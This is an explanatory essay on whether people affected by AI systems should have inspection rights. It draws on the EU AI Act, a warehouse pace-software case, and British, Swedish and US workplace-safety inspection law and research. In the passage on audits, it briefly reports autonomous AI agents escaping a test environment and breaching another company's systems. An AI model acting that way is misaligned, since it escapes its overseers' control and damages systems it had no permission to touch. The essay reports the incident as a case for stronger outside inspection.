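# Should people affected by AI systems have a right to inspect them?

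## What a right to inspect an AI system means

A right to inspect an AI system is a legal power to examine the system directly, without first proving that it has harmed anyone. A state regulator, the people affected by the system, or both could have this power. Most of the argument is about who should hold it. The EU's AI Act reserves close examination for public authorities. By contrast, workplace safety law in Britain and some other countries has for decades let workers' representatives inspect workplaces alongside the state.

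Suppose a woman picks goods from warehouse shelves at a pace set by software that her employer bought from another company. Several people on her shift have hurt their backs since the software arrived, and she suspects, perhaps wrongly, that the pace is the cause. The only part of the system she sees is the target on her handheld scanner.

Her suspicion resembles a real case in the US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a staff report on Amazon's warehouses. An internal Amazon study from 2021 found that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded that number. The researchers also advised using software to monitor picking rates,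 CBS News reported, so the same kind of tool can help protect workers. A second internal study, Project Soteria, led its team to propose a slower pace, but Amazon rejected the proposal. Amazon disputes the committee's account. Its spokesperson said in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* that another team had checked Soteria's findings on pace and injury and judged them invalid. The estimate, the proposal and the rebuttal all came from inside Amazon, and a picker has no power to inspect the company's files.

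### Six kinds of access

People use "transparency" for at least six different things, and the picker could have any one of them without the rest.

Notice is the weakest form of the right to inspect. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system on them. "High-risk" is the Act's category for uses that may affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam explains in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) that it generally includes software that performs an employer's functions. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The picker would be notified that a system sets her pace, which she already knows.

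An explanation goes further, but covers only one decision. *Article 86* lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system what part the system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her, and what the decision's main elements were. If the employer dismissed the picker for missing her targets, she could ask why. The answer would cover her own dismissal, but not the figure she wants, which is the injury rate among everyone who works at that pace.

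Consultation happens earlier, while the employer can still change its mind. Britain's *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* require employers to consult safety representatives, who are workers appointed by a recognised union, "in good time" about the health and safety consequences of new technologies. These representatives can object to the pace software before it goes live, though they have to rely largely on the employer's description of it. The AI Act adds no consultation duty here, but *Recital 92* leaves in place existing duties to inform and consult workers under EU and national law.

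Anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the AI Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. A complaint leaves any inspection to the authority. AKOS's *Obligations regarding other AI systems* says the authority takes complaints "into account", which does not commit it to carrying out an inspection.

With inspection, the exposed people or their representatives go and look. Under the 1977 Regulations, safety representatives may inspect the workplace every three months on written notice, and sooner after an accident that the employer must report or a substantial change in working conditions. They can talk to employees in private and copy the safety documents that the law makes the employer keep. Nobody has to show a breach first. The picker's representative could time the work in the aisles and then ask for the accident records. (In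 New South Wales, a 2026 law adds a power for licensed union officials to demand the employer's help in inspecting software, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains.)

An audit compares a system with a stated expectation, often in great technical depth, but its weakness is that the company being audited may set the terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed beforehand, whereas an inspector with legal powers would have brought her own. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. *Outsider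 Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems from finance to nursing homes, argues that when a company picks the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope, the result may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself. A union could also commission an audit of the pace software, but its auditor would still need permission or a legal right to examine it.

### Developer, deployer and affected party

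The company that wrote the pace software is its developer. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system on or around other people. The picker is an affected party, a person or group exposed to the system's effects who neither builds nor runs it. A firm that writes its own warehouse software is both developer and deployer.

The AI Act has close equivalents for two of these terms. Article 3 calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers firms that commission a system and market it under their own name. It defines "deployer" much as above. It does not define "affected person", although other articles use the phrase. RTR, the Austrian regulator, points out that affected persons are not among the Act's "actors".

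Much of the difficulty with inspecting AI arises because one organisation develops the system and another uses it. A worker would most likely ask her employer, which may know little about what it bought. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets that AI vendors filled in for US local governments. In 21 of them the vendor gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 named a performance measure. In 22 of the 39 the vendor disclosed little or nothing about training data. These forms are voluntary and mostly public, so vendors have reasons to hold back that a private contract might remove. But *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which covers early-warning systems that institutions use on their students, describes a contract that makes matters worse. The vendor knows the data and what the system optimises for, and the institution knows its students,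 but under the contract neither can use the other's knowledge in its decisions.

The 1977 Regulations require an employer to give safety representatives the information they need, but only information "within the employer's knowledge". This limits what an inspection can reveal, because the duty doesn't cover anything the developer never told the employer.

How much of a problem this is depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks and varied three things: how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response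 to another. The picker's question is closer to the first kind. She needs to compare pick rates with injury records, and her employer probably holds both. She would need the developer to find out why the software chose that pace, or whether it slows down for tired workers as the sales material promised.

### Four steps of detection

Detection means finding an existing hazard or breach. Somebody has to be present, be able to see the relevant thing, recognise a problem in it, and get it acted on. If any of these four steps fails, the others achieve nothing.

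Affected people, such as warehouse pickers, have a great advantage over inspectors because they are there every shift. Inspections can also change the conditions being inspected. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. An employer could lower a pace target for the day far more easily than a hospital can clean a ward, though logs might reveal the change, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a picker sees only the system's effects. She knows her own target but can't see a pattern across three hundred colleagues any better than an outsider can.

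Regulators can see much more of a high-risk AI system than an affected person without an inspection right, who sees only what the deployer shows her. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities full access to the system's documentation and the data sets behind it, where their tasks require it. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have proved insufficient.

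Recognition is the least predictable step. Regulators have trained staff and can compare one site with another, but they can miss a problem for years because nobody thought to measure it. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition products but did not check for demographic differences until an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, had run its own audit. Raji and colleagues recount that Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), members of queer communities examined four AI systems and identified harms that, in their view, existing governance frameworks do not account for. But Raji and colleagues also report that communities often struggle to find concrete evidence of a harm or the vocabulary to describe it. The picker knows that her back hurts, but whether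 the pace, the height of the shelves or her age caused the pain is a statistical question. Two internal teams at Amazon had the data and could not agree on the answer.

A regulator is also better placed to get a problem acted on, because it can issue orders and penalties. A British safety representative, by contrast, can raise the problem with the employer and talk to the inspector. If the fault is in the software's design, even a willing employer may have to wait for the developer to fix it.

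An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how the two sides combine. Suppose a regulator has a 5% chance of being on site while the hazard exists, a 90% chance of seeing the relevant records, a 50% chance of recognising the problem and a 90% chance of forcing a change. Multiplied together, these give about a 2% chance of dealing with the hazard. The picker's chances at the same four steps are 100%, 10%, 40% and 30%, which give about 1%. Working separately, they deal with perhaps 3% of hazards. If her call brings the regulator in, however, her 100% chance of being present replaces his 5%, and the total rises to about 40%. If he answers only one call in four, it falls to about 10%.

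### Three answers

One answer is to leave inspection to regulators alone. They can examine systems in the most depth, and the AI Act binds them to confidentiality. They can serve every workplace, whereas the 1977 Regulations give representatives only to workers whose employer recognises a union. One examination of a developer could protect workers at all of its customers, which inspecting a single warehouse cannot do. Pace data is also personal data about colleagues, and the law firm HWL Ebsworth reports that the New South Wales opposition attacked union inspection of software on privacy grounds. If there are too few inspectors, a supporter of this view would hire more, because the problem is a shortage of money and giving the work to untrained people would not fix it. Raji and colleagues judged in 2022 that US agencies lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and a bill that year proposed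 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission.

A middle option is to let affected people trigger an official inspection or accompany the inspector. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) quotes a proposal by the campaign group Access Now to let affected people, or groups representing them, flag harms and "thereby trigger investigations by enforcement bodies". In the United States, workers' representatives have a "walkaround right" to accompany government safety inspectors on visits. This approach is attractive because people who were there can supply leads to officials who have the access to investigate and a duty to protect trade secrets. There is some evidence that such leads are useful. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite findings that people in low-income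 and minority neighbourhoods complain less about street conditions, so a system that relies on complaints can send inspectors to the wrong places.

The most demanding answer gives affected parties the power to inspect by themselves, usually through a representative and in addition to whatever the regulator does. Its supporters argue that a right to accompany an official inspector is useless if no inspector comes. They can also point out that affected people are seldom involved in deciding what to test. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, 32% of respondents reported that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. On secrecy, Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) offers them some support. It accepts that disclosure can expose trade secrets or let people game a system, but argues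 that developers and deployers also invoke these risks to hide choices that suit themselves. It proposes varying disclosure by audience. A safety representative could then see the pace rules and injury counts without a rival firm seeing anything. The AI Act leaves room for this, since a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

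### Why workplace safety is the best available test

These answers differ over facts as well as principles, including whether exposed people find things that officials miss and how much of a burden their inspections impose. AI law is too new to provide the evidence, but workplace safety has long had both kinds of inspection. The British right for workers' representatives to inspect took effect on 1 October 1978. State inspectors and workers' representatives look at the same premises, some workplaces have representatives and others do not, and someone counts the violations and injuries. The picker's case is already a matter of workplace safety. The comparison is weaker when the hazard is inside a model rather than visible on a walk round, and when the people affected are the general public rather than employees.

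A fair test of the effect of safety representatives has to compare similar workplaces. Unions may be most common in large or dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison of injury rates could make representatives look harmful. Recorded injuries can also rise because representatives get people to report them, even if no more workers are hurt. British safety representatives have paid time off, training and consultation as well as the right to inspect, and a good result might owe more to the other three than to inspection. The test should measure how much representatives add where a regulator is already at work, after subtracting false alarms and abuse, and whether the state would have found more hazards by spending the same money on extra inspectors.

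## How workplace inspection rights work

Britain, Sweden and the United States all let workers take part in workplace inspections, but through different people. British safety representatives are colleagues who work on the same site, while Swedish regional representatives are union appointees who work elsewhere. American representatives may only accompany a government inspector, so they have to wait for one to come. The choice of representative affects how soon someone looks at a hazard, what they can read and who has to respond.

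### Britain: a colleague inspects

Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, a British safety representative gains their powers when the recognised union writes to the employer with the representative's name and the group they represent. The employer cannot veto the appointment. Where reasonably practicable, a representative should have two years' service with the employer or two years in similar work. The role ends if the union withdraws the appointment, or if the representative resigns or leaves the workplace. Actors' and musicians' unions may appoint people who don't work for the employer, presumably because their members move from one engagement to the next.

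Union representatives may act for every worker on the site, including non-members, according to staff instructions from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator. Workers whose employer recognises no union can have elected representatives under separate 1996 regulations, but their role is weaker. Inspection is one of the legal functions of union-appointed representatives, whereas HSE's *Consulting with representatives* treats involving elected representatives in inspections as good practice.

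Representatives can repeat a routine inspection before three months have passed if the employer agrees. They can also do so without the employer's agreement, after consulting it, if working conditions have changed substantially, "whether because of the introduction of new machinery or otherwise", or if HSE has published new information about a relevant hazard. New pace-setting software could plausibly count as a substantial change, although the rule was drafted in 1977, surely with machines in mind.

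Representatives can also inspect after an accident, a dangerous near miss or a disease that the employer must report to the authorities, or after an injury that keeps someone from their normal work for more than three days. The site has to be safe to enter, and the interests of the workers they represent must be at stake. They have to give notice only where that is reasonably practicable, and they can inspect other parts of the workplace to find the cause. At the warehouse in the previous section, a strained back that kept a picker off work for four days would be enough. For pain that people work through, the representative would have to rely instead on a general function of investigating potential hazards and employees' complaints, which doesn't require an accident.

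During an inspection the employer or a manager may be present in the workplace, but must also provide facilities for representatives to investigate independently.

Access to paper is more complicated, because the Regulations treat documents and information differently. The right to copy documents that safety law makes the employer keep covers the warehouse's record of longer injuries, but not the health records of identifiable people. It probably doesn't cover the settings of the pace software, since no safety law obviously requires the employer to keep them. For those, the representative would have to rely on the employer's duty to share what it knows, which comes with five exceptions:

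- information whose disclosure would harm national security
- information that another law forbids the employer to disclose
- information about a specific individual who has not consented
- information that the employer obtained for legal proceedings
- information whose disclosure would substantially injure the employer's business, or the business of whoever supplied the information

The last exception matters most for software, because it protects the vendor as well as the employer. It applies only if the injury to the business would come from something other than the information's "effect on health, safety or welfare at work". A vendor might use it to keep a scheduling method from competitors, but an employer could not use it to hide an injury rate because the number would be embarrassing. For much other material, such as the formula that turns past pick rates into tomorrow's target, the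 commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate. The employer decides first whether the exception applies, and the Regulations contain no procedure for challenging that decision.

After an inspection, the representative can make representations to the employer but can't order it to act. HSE's *Consulting workers on health and safety* (2012), which combines an official code with guidance, describes some of what should happen next. Representatives record what they found on a report form. An employer who decides not to act should give its reasons in writing, and representatives should have the chance to inspect again after a repair. They may bring in outside technical advisers only if the employer agrees, which would be a serious restriction in a dispute about software. Two representatives acting together can also require the employer to set up a safety committee within three months.

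The employer must allow representatives whatever paid time is "necessary" for their functions, plus reasonable training. Under the Regulations, none of these functions imposes a duty on the representative, so a volunteer who overlooks a faulty machine guard has not broken a duty to find it. This protection presumably makes it easier to find volunteers.

The remedy depends on which right the employer denies. A representative whose employer refuses time off, or pay for it, has three months to complain to an employment tribunal, which can award compensation. The Regulations give no such claim to a representative whose employer keeps them out of a loading bay or refuses them a document. State inspectors are responsible for enforcing those rights.

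### When the British rights fail in practice

According to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, the state safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traditionally saw consultation with workers as an "industrial relations matter" and advised its inspectors not to get involved. The TUC has an interest in saying so, but it also quotes HSE's own estimate from 2005 that about six in ten workers in Great Britain were not consulted on health and safety, either directly or through representatives, even though the law required it. HSE issued new material on consultation for its inspectors in December 2006.

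HSE had by then paid for a study of the problem. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, reviewed earlier research and carried out ten case studies in the chemicals and construction industries. Some cases had union representatives, some had other kinds of representation and some had none. The researchers drew up a list of conditions from these cases that representation needs to work, and most of the cases did not meet them.

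The law is the only condition for worker inspection to work that a legislature can supply just by passing regulations. Another condition is effective inspection from outside, because a manager who knows that no inspector will ever ask about the last safety report can ignore it. On this account, worker inspection depends on a strong regulator, so it could not replace a weak one.

Management has to cooperate too. Walters and colleagues found that senior managers need to be committed to safety and to involving workers in it, and need the capacity to manage that way. The 1977 Regulations can compel an employer to release a representative for an afternoon, but they can't make a supervisor cover the representative's work without complaint or a director read the findings with an open mind.

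Inspection also takes skill, because somebody has to evaluate hazards competently and know how to control them. Training therefore matters, and the representative's union is an important source of help. The researchers included outside union support among the conditions, along with representatives who are independent of management and stay in touch with the people they represent. For example, a representative who has lost contact with the night shift will not hear about a hazard that appears only at night.

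The researchers chose the chemicals industry as a favourable case because they expected a strong commitment to safety and arrangements close to those in the Regulations. But the five chemicals cases differed widely. Representation was most developed where management already ran safety systematically, and those sites had better accident records than the industry average. Five cases are too few to show which caused which, and good managers may give representatives more time and attention. But the pattern suggests that the right was least used where safety management was poor, which is where independent inspection would have been most useful.

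Britain's arrangement also serves workers without a union poorly, and better training would not fix that. At the time of the study, about seven million of roughly 21 million workers in the UK belonged to a union, and Walters and colleagues judged the later rules for workers without union representation an inadequate substitute. Small firms are particularly difficult to cover because a business with eight employees may have nobody willing to take on the role. Sweden handles this problem differently.

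### Sweden: representatives who work somewhere else

Swedish unions can appoint regional safety representatives (*regionala skyddsombud*) who are not employed at the workplaces they visit. According to a Swedish government inquiry (Regeringen, 2022), they operate at smaller workplaces without a safety committee, the joint body of managers and workers at larger workplaces. The law also requires the union to have at least one member at the site. The state pays part of the cost through a grant.

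A regional safety representative can enter a workplace without an accident or a suspected breach, whereas an Australian entry permit holder enters to look into a suspected breach. LO, the Swedish confederation of mainly blue-collar unions, tells its representatives that they have a right of access within the area their union appointed them to cover, and that they represent all workers there, including those in another union or none. The area often follows the boundaries of the union's collective agreement. If the site has a local safety representative, the regional representative should consult them whenever possible.

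Sweden's Work Environment Act entitles representatives to the documents and information they need for the role. More importantly, it gives them a way to get the state to respond to what they find. In outline, the representative first asks the employer to fix or investigate a problem. The employer must confirm the request in writing if asked, and must answer without delay. If it doesn't, or if the answer is unsatisfactory, the representative can take the request to the Work Environment Authority, the Swedish labour inspectorate, which must then consider whether to issue an order or a prohibition. In the most dangerous cases, representatives can also halt the work until the inspectorate decides. A British representative can ring HSE, but the 1977 Regulations don't oblige HSE to rule on the complaint.

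A regional representative comes from outside the firm and does not depend on the employer for a wage, so she can press a complaint that an employee in a firm of eight might keep quiet about. She also sees many similar workplaces and can tell an unusual hazard from a normal one. But she is not there every shift, so she finds a problem only if someone on site tells her about it or she happens to visit at the right time.

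Swedes argue about the membership requirement. Regional representatives cannot enter a workplace that has no union members, even if it has a collective agreement. A government bill would have given the representatives access to more workplaces. Arbetsmarknadsutskottet's *Utvidgad tillträdesrätt för de regionala skyddsombuden*, a report from parliament's labour market committee in the 2019/20 session, recommended rejecting the bill and asked the government for an inquiry into the representatives' effect. The Social Democrats, the Left Party and the Greens dissented, and they entered reservations on the same question in a later committee report from Riksdagen, Sweden's parliament.

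The case for wider access is clearest in construction. A parliamentary motion published by Riksdagen proposes letting regional representatives enter every workplace with a collective agreement, and cites the growing share of posted workers, whom foreign employers send to Sweden for a limited time. These workers seem unlikely to have joined a Swedish union, and representatives have no right to enter a site where the union has no members. The motion also notes that a building site can change greatly in a short time, while the machines in a factory stay in place. It asserts that regional representatives save lives, but the committee wanted an inquiry to establish whether they do.

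Employers object to the union's role itself. The confederation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Dags att tänka nytt* proposes that employees should choose whoever is best suited as their representative, with no priority for unions, and that independent people should replace the regional representatives. Unionen, a large white-collar union, thinks wider access linked to collective agreements may be important and supports a larger state grant. But it insists that representatives should keep working through cooperation, and that the state must not push its own responsibilities onto unions and employers.

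The disagreement over whether a union representative should need a member at a workplace to inspect it is about consent. A worker who has joined the union has in some sense invited the representative in. If no worker has joined, the representative's authority has to come from the collective agreement or directly from the law, and the employer can fairly ask whom the representative is acting for. Requiring a member settles that question, but it excludes the workers who have the least protection of their own.

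### The United States: a companion for the inspector

American law gives workers no general power to inspect workplaces on their own. Under Section 8(e) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, when an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tours a workplace, a representative of the employer and a representative "authorized by" the employees must each have the opportunity to come along to aid the inspection. The inspector decides when to visit, settles disputes about who represents whom, and can remove anyone whose conduct interferes with a fair and orderly inspection. Employers can keep the workers' representative out of areas that contain trade secrets.

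People have long fought over whether the representative can be an outsider. Under OSHA's original 1971 regulation, representatives "shall be" employees, but the inspector could admit a third party, such as a safety engineer or an industrial hygienist, with good cause if that person was reasonably necessary to an effective and thorough inspection. In 2013 a steelworkers' union official asked OSHA whether workers without a collective agreement could choose someone from a union or a community group, and OSHA replied that they could.

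The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, sued over that letter in 2016. In February 2017 a federal judge in Texas found that the letter "flatly contradicts" the 1971 regulation and that OSHA could not change a regulation without formal rulemaking. The judge was ruling on OSHA's request to dismiss the case, and he let the procedural claim go forward, according to Constangy's *Rulemaking may be needed for OSHA to include union reps in inspections* (2017). He did not accept the rest of the challenge and found OSHA's reading of the Act itself "persuasive and valid", since the Act requires only that the employees authorise the representative. OSHA withdrew the letter in April 2017.

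The ruling left OSHA free to try again through the proper procedure, which it did with a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024) in April and in effect since 31 May 2024. The representative may now be either an employee or a third party. Inspectors can admit a third party for knowledge of similar workplaces or hazards, or for language or communication skills, as well as for technical qualifications. For example, a worker who speaks only Spanish might tell a Spanish-speaking representative about a machine problem he would never mention to an inspector with his supervisor interpreting. The inspector must still find good cause why the third party is reasonably necessary.

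Twelve business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and a trade association for warehouse companies, sued in Texas on 21 May 2024, before the rule took effect. They argue that the rule exceeds OSHA's powers and, more politically, that it has little to do with safety. The Chamber says that the rule opens non-union sites to organisers, activists, plaintiffs' lawyers and even competitors, and that some organisers have publicly admitted they want it for recruitment. Associated Builders and Contractors, a construction trade body, adds that an outside union representative or community organiser could now turn up on any site, unionised or not.

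OSHA replied in the Federal Register mainly by pointing to the inspector's control over the inspection. Representatives are there to aid the inspection, an outsider has to be reasonably necessary to it, and the inspector can exclude anyone who disrupts it. OSHA also concluded that employees sometimes tell a trusted representative things they would not tell an official. It described the rule as narrow and said it still protected employers' privacy and property. OSHA later defended the rule in court in its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss or, in the Alternative, for Summary Judgment* (2024), and worker organisations supported it in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Worker Advocacy Groups* (2024).

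These safeguards govern organisers' conduct, but the objection is partly about their motives. An organiser can behave properly, point out a blocked fire exit and still leave with a better idea of whom to approach about joining the union. The employers are probably right that some unions see this as a benefit. That doesn't necessarily make the inspection worse, and a union that wants to impress potential members has a good reason to find real hazards. It is hard to tell whether organisers would abuse the rule, because hardly anyone has used it.

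The rule's legal status is unsettled. Sidley's *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026), a law firm's note from February, describes the rule as technically in effect, under challenge, and subject to "little to no use" by federal OSHA. The Chamber still listed its lawsuit as pending in July. The National Association of Manufacturers has asked the labor secretary to rescind the rule, but the list of OSHA's planned rulemakings that Orr & Reno (2026) summarised in July contains no proposal to do so. The rule therefore remained in force but mostly unused going into the second half of 2026.

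A separate ruling may encourage the plaintiffs. On 21 July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, held that section 8 of the Act does not authorise OSHA to make employers record work-related mental illnesses, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports. The walkaround right is in the same section, but it has a stronger basis in the text because section 8(e) explicitly mentions a workers' representative and does not state that the representative must be an employee.

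Many states run their own safety agencies, and OSHA gave them six months to adopt rules at least as effective as the federal one. Michigan and Kentucky have done so, and California proposed its own version in February 2026. If the Texas court strikes down the federal rule, some states could keep theirs. But a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* points out that Kentucky and Indiana have statutes that bar them from going further than federal OSHA.

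### The three schemes compared

| | Britain: safety representative | Sweden: regional safety representative | United States: walkaround representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the right** | An employee at the workplace, with rare exceptions | A union appointee from outside the workplace | An employee, or a third party whom the inspector accepts as reasonably necessary |
| **Who appoints** | A union that the employer recognises | A union with at least one member at the site | The employees; the inspector settles disputes |
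| **What triggers an inspection** | Three months since the last one, a substantial change, new official information on a hazard, or an accident or injury of a listed kind | No specific event needed | OSHA's decision to inspect |
| **Notice to the employer** | Reasonable written notice for routine inspections; after an accident, notice where practicable | No fixed period in the Act | None due from the representative, who arrives with the inspector |
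| **What the holder may see** | The workplace, private talks with employees, and other safety information that the employer has, with five exceptions | The workplace, and documents and information needed for the role | What the inspector tours, except trade-secret areas that the employer closes off |
| **What the holder may copy** | Documents that safety law makes the employer keep, except identifiable health records | The Act guarantees access to documents needed for the role | Section 8(e) gives no separate right to copy documents |
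| **What must follow** | No binding order; under HSE's guidance the employer should give written reasons for not acting | The employer must answer; if it fails to, the inspectorate must consider an order when asked | OSHA decides whether to penalise the employer |
| **Who is left out** | Workers whose employer recognises no union | Workers at small sites with no union members | Workers at any site that OSHA does not visit |

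## Whether representatives help inspectors find more violations

The American arrangement gives workers the least power of the three, but it has produced the best evidence. OSHA's database records what prompted each inspection, whether a union representative accompanied the inspector, and which violations the inspector cited, so researchers can compare workplaces with and without unions. Private-sector workers in the United States may complain to OSHA and send someone on the walkaround whether or not they have a union, so the comparison measures only what a union adds to those rights. It doesn't show what British safety representatives find when they carry out their own inspections.

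Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, made an early comparison of unionised and non-union factories, using 1985 records from American manufacturing. The unionised factories were much more likely to be inspected and to have a workers' representative take part. Inspectors also cited more violations and imposed higher penalties at the unionised factories. Weil (2004), in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents*, adds that inspections at unionised workplaces lasted longer and that employers there had less time to fix what the inspector found.

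These gaps are large, but unions may not have caused them, since a dangerous workplace gives workers a reason to unionise and OSHA a reason to visit. To measure the union's effect separately from the danger's, a researcher needs to compare workplaces that are alike in everything except the union.

### Close union elections

Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. A union that gets more than half of the votes is certified as the workers' bargaining agent by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs these elections. A workplace where the union got 52% is probably much like one where it got 48%, but only the first ends up with a certified union. If OSHA's dealings with the two then differ, the union is the likely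 reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The sample contains 31,052 workplaces that held union elections between 1985 and 2009. Each election had at least 20 voters, and Sojourner and Yang excluded workplaces with any sign of an earlier union. They matched the workplaces by name and address to OSHA's records up to 2011 and found at least one record for about 26% of them. For most outcomes, they used elections in which the union got between 35% and 65% of the vote. They fitted a straight line to the results on each side of the 50% mark and measured the gap between the two lines at that mark. They adjusted for each workplace's record before the vote and for the dangers of its industry.

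| Outcome after the vote | Estimated effect of a union win | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspections per 1,000 workplaces a year | 7.2 more (the average was 30) | 0.6 to 13.9 more |
| Share of inspections with a union representative present | 7.1 percentage points higher | 5.3 to 8.9 points higher |
| Violations cited per 100 workplaces a year | 2.2 more | 0.3 to 4.1 more |
| Penalties per workplace a year, in 2014 dollars | $139 more | About zero to $280 more |

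The violation and penalty figures are approximate because Sojourner and Yang measured both with indexes that combine several kinds of violation, then converted the results into counts and dollars. The penalty result is the least certain of the four because its interval just reaches zero.

The effect on attendance is the clearest. The attendance rate for representatives was about 2% before the vote, so a rise of 7 points is large. Both numbers are too low for actual inspections, because Sojourner and Yang entered a zero for every workplace without an inspection. They estimate that where OSHA did inspect, a union win raised the chance of a representative joining the inspector by about 27 points.

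### More visits or more found on each visit

A rise in citations could mean that inspectors visit more often, that they notice more on each visit, or that the workplace has more violations.

More frequent visits are part of the explanation. OSHA schedules some inspections centrally, which it calls "programmed" inspections, and carries out others in response to complaints. A union win had no detectable effect on the number of programmed inspections. Almost all of the increase came from complaint inspections, which rose by about 7.4 per 1,000 workplaces a year. This also supports the method, because OSHA's central schedule takes no account of unions, and a jump in programmed inspections would have suggested that the two groups of workplaces differed in some other way.

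Sojourner and Yang found no change in the share of inspections that turned up at least one violation. But about two thirds of the effect on the violation index remained after they adjusted for the number of visits, which suggests that inspectors at the unionised workplaces cited more violations, or worse ones, when they found any. If unions made no difference here, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

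Even this adjustment may overstate the representative's effect, because it accounts for the number of visits but not their type. The extra visits were mostly prompted by complaints, and an inspector checking a specific allegation may find more violations than an inspector on a routine visit, whether or not a representative is present.

Programmed inspections are a cleaner test of whether the representative's presence helps, because unions did not change how often they happened. Representatives attended more of them after a union win, by 3 points on the same diluted measure. The estimated effect on violations was positive but only about half the size of its 95% margin of error, so chance could easily account for it. The estimate for penalties was larger relative to its margin of error but still smaller than it. Because attendance rose so little, an effect would have been clear only if representatives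 had greatly changed the inspections they joined. The study therefore does not settle whether having a representative present helps the inspector.

Citations may also rise without representatives helping inspectors find anything. If a representative points out a missing machine guard in front of everyone, the inspector may cite a violation he had already seen and would otherwise have settled by speaking to the manager. Or the workplace may have become less safe. Sojourner and Yang raise the possibility that employers who have to pay higher union wages spend less on safety, which would leave more violations for inspectors to cite.

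### How far to trust the estimates

One problem is that luck alone doesn't seem to decide the close elections. The number of workplaces jumps at the 50% line by more than chance would explain, whereas luck would put about as many just above the line as just below it. Employers and unions can dispute individual ballots after a tight count, and whoever tends to win those disputes may differ in other ways that matter for safety.

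Sojourner and Yang answer this fairly well. Before the vote, workplaces where the union went on to win narrowly and those where it narrowly lost had similar records of inspections, violations and penalties, and were in industries with similar injury rates. The results also changed little when they left out the closest elections.

The extra enforcement appeared only where the union won with 50% to 55% of the vote, which is harder to explain. Sojourner and Yang doubt that this is a statistical accident. They suggest that a union with strong support can get hazards fixed by other means, while a weak one turns to OSHA. That is plausible, but a weak union also has more reason to use complaints as a bargaining tactic. Either way, the same increase may not follow in workplaces where a large majority wanted the union.

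Other features of the study make the estimates too small. Only about half of certified unions sign a first contract with the employer, so many workplaces in the "union" group never had a working union. Sojourner and Yang also couldn't tell a workplace that OSHA had not visited from one that had closed, which probably hides some of the effect.

The larger limitation for anyone designing an inspection right is that the election results measure the effect of a union. A union brings legal knowledge, paid staff, protection from dismissal and a channel for grievances. The results can't show which of these produced the complaints, or whether workers would complain more if a law gave them only a representative.

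In 1991 Oregon began requiring workplace safety committees. *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?* (Weil, 1999) compared OSHA inspection records for the two years before the change and the two years after. Enforcement became considerably stronger in unionised workplaces but only slightly stronger in non-union ones, which widened the gap between them. Large non-union workplaces saw a more noticeable increase. Overall, the requirement did much more where a union was already there to use it, although a committee is not the same as a right to inspect, and two years is a short period.

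### Why workers complain less than they could

Weil's 2004 chapter explains this by comparing costs and benefits. Suppose that repairing a ventilation system would be worth $50 to each of 300 workers, and that the worker who reports the problem would pay $500 to avoid the risk of retaliation. Her complaint would be worth $15,000 to the workforce, but she would be $450 worse off, so she keeps quiet. A union can weigh the benefit to all 300. It also knows how to file a complaint, and its contract with the employer usually makes it harder to sack the person who spoke up.

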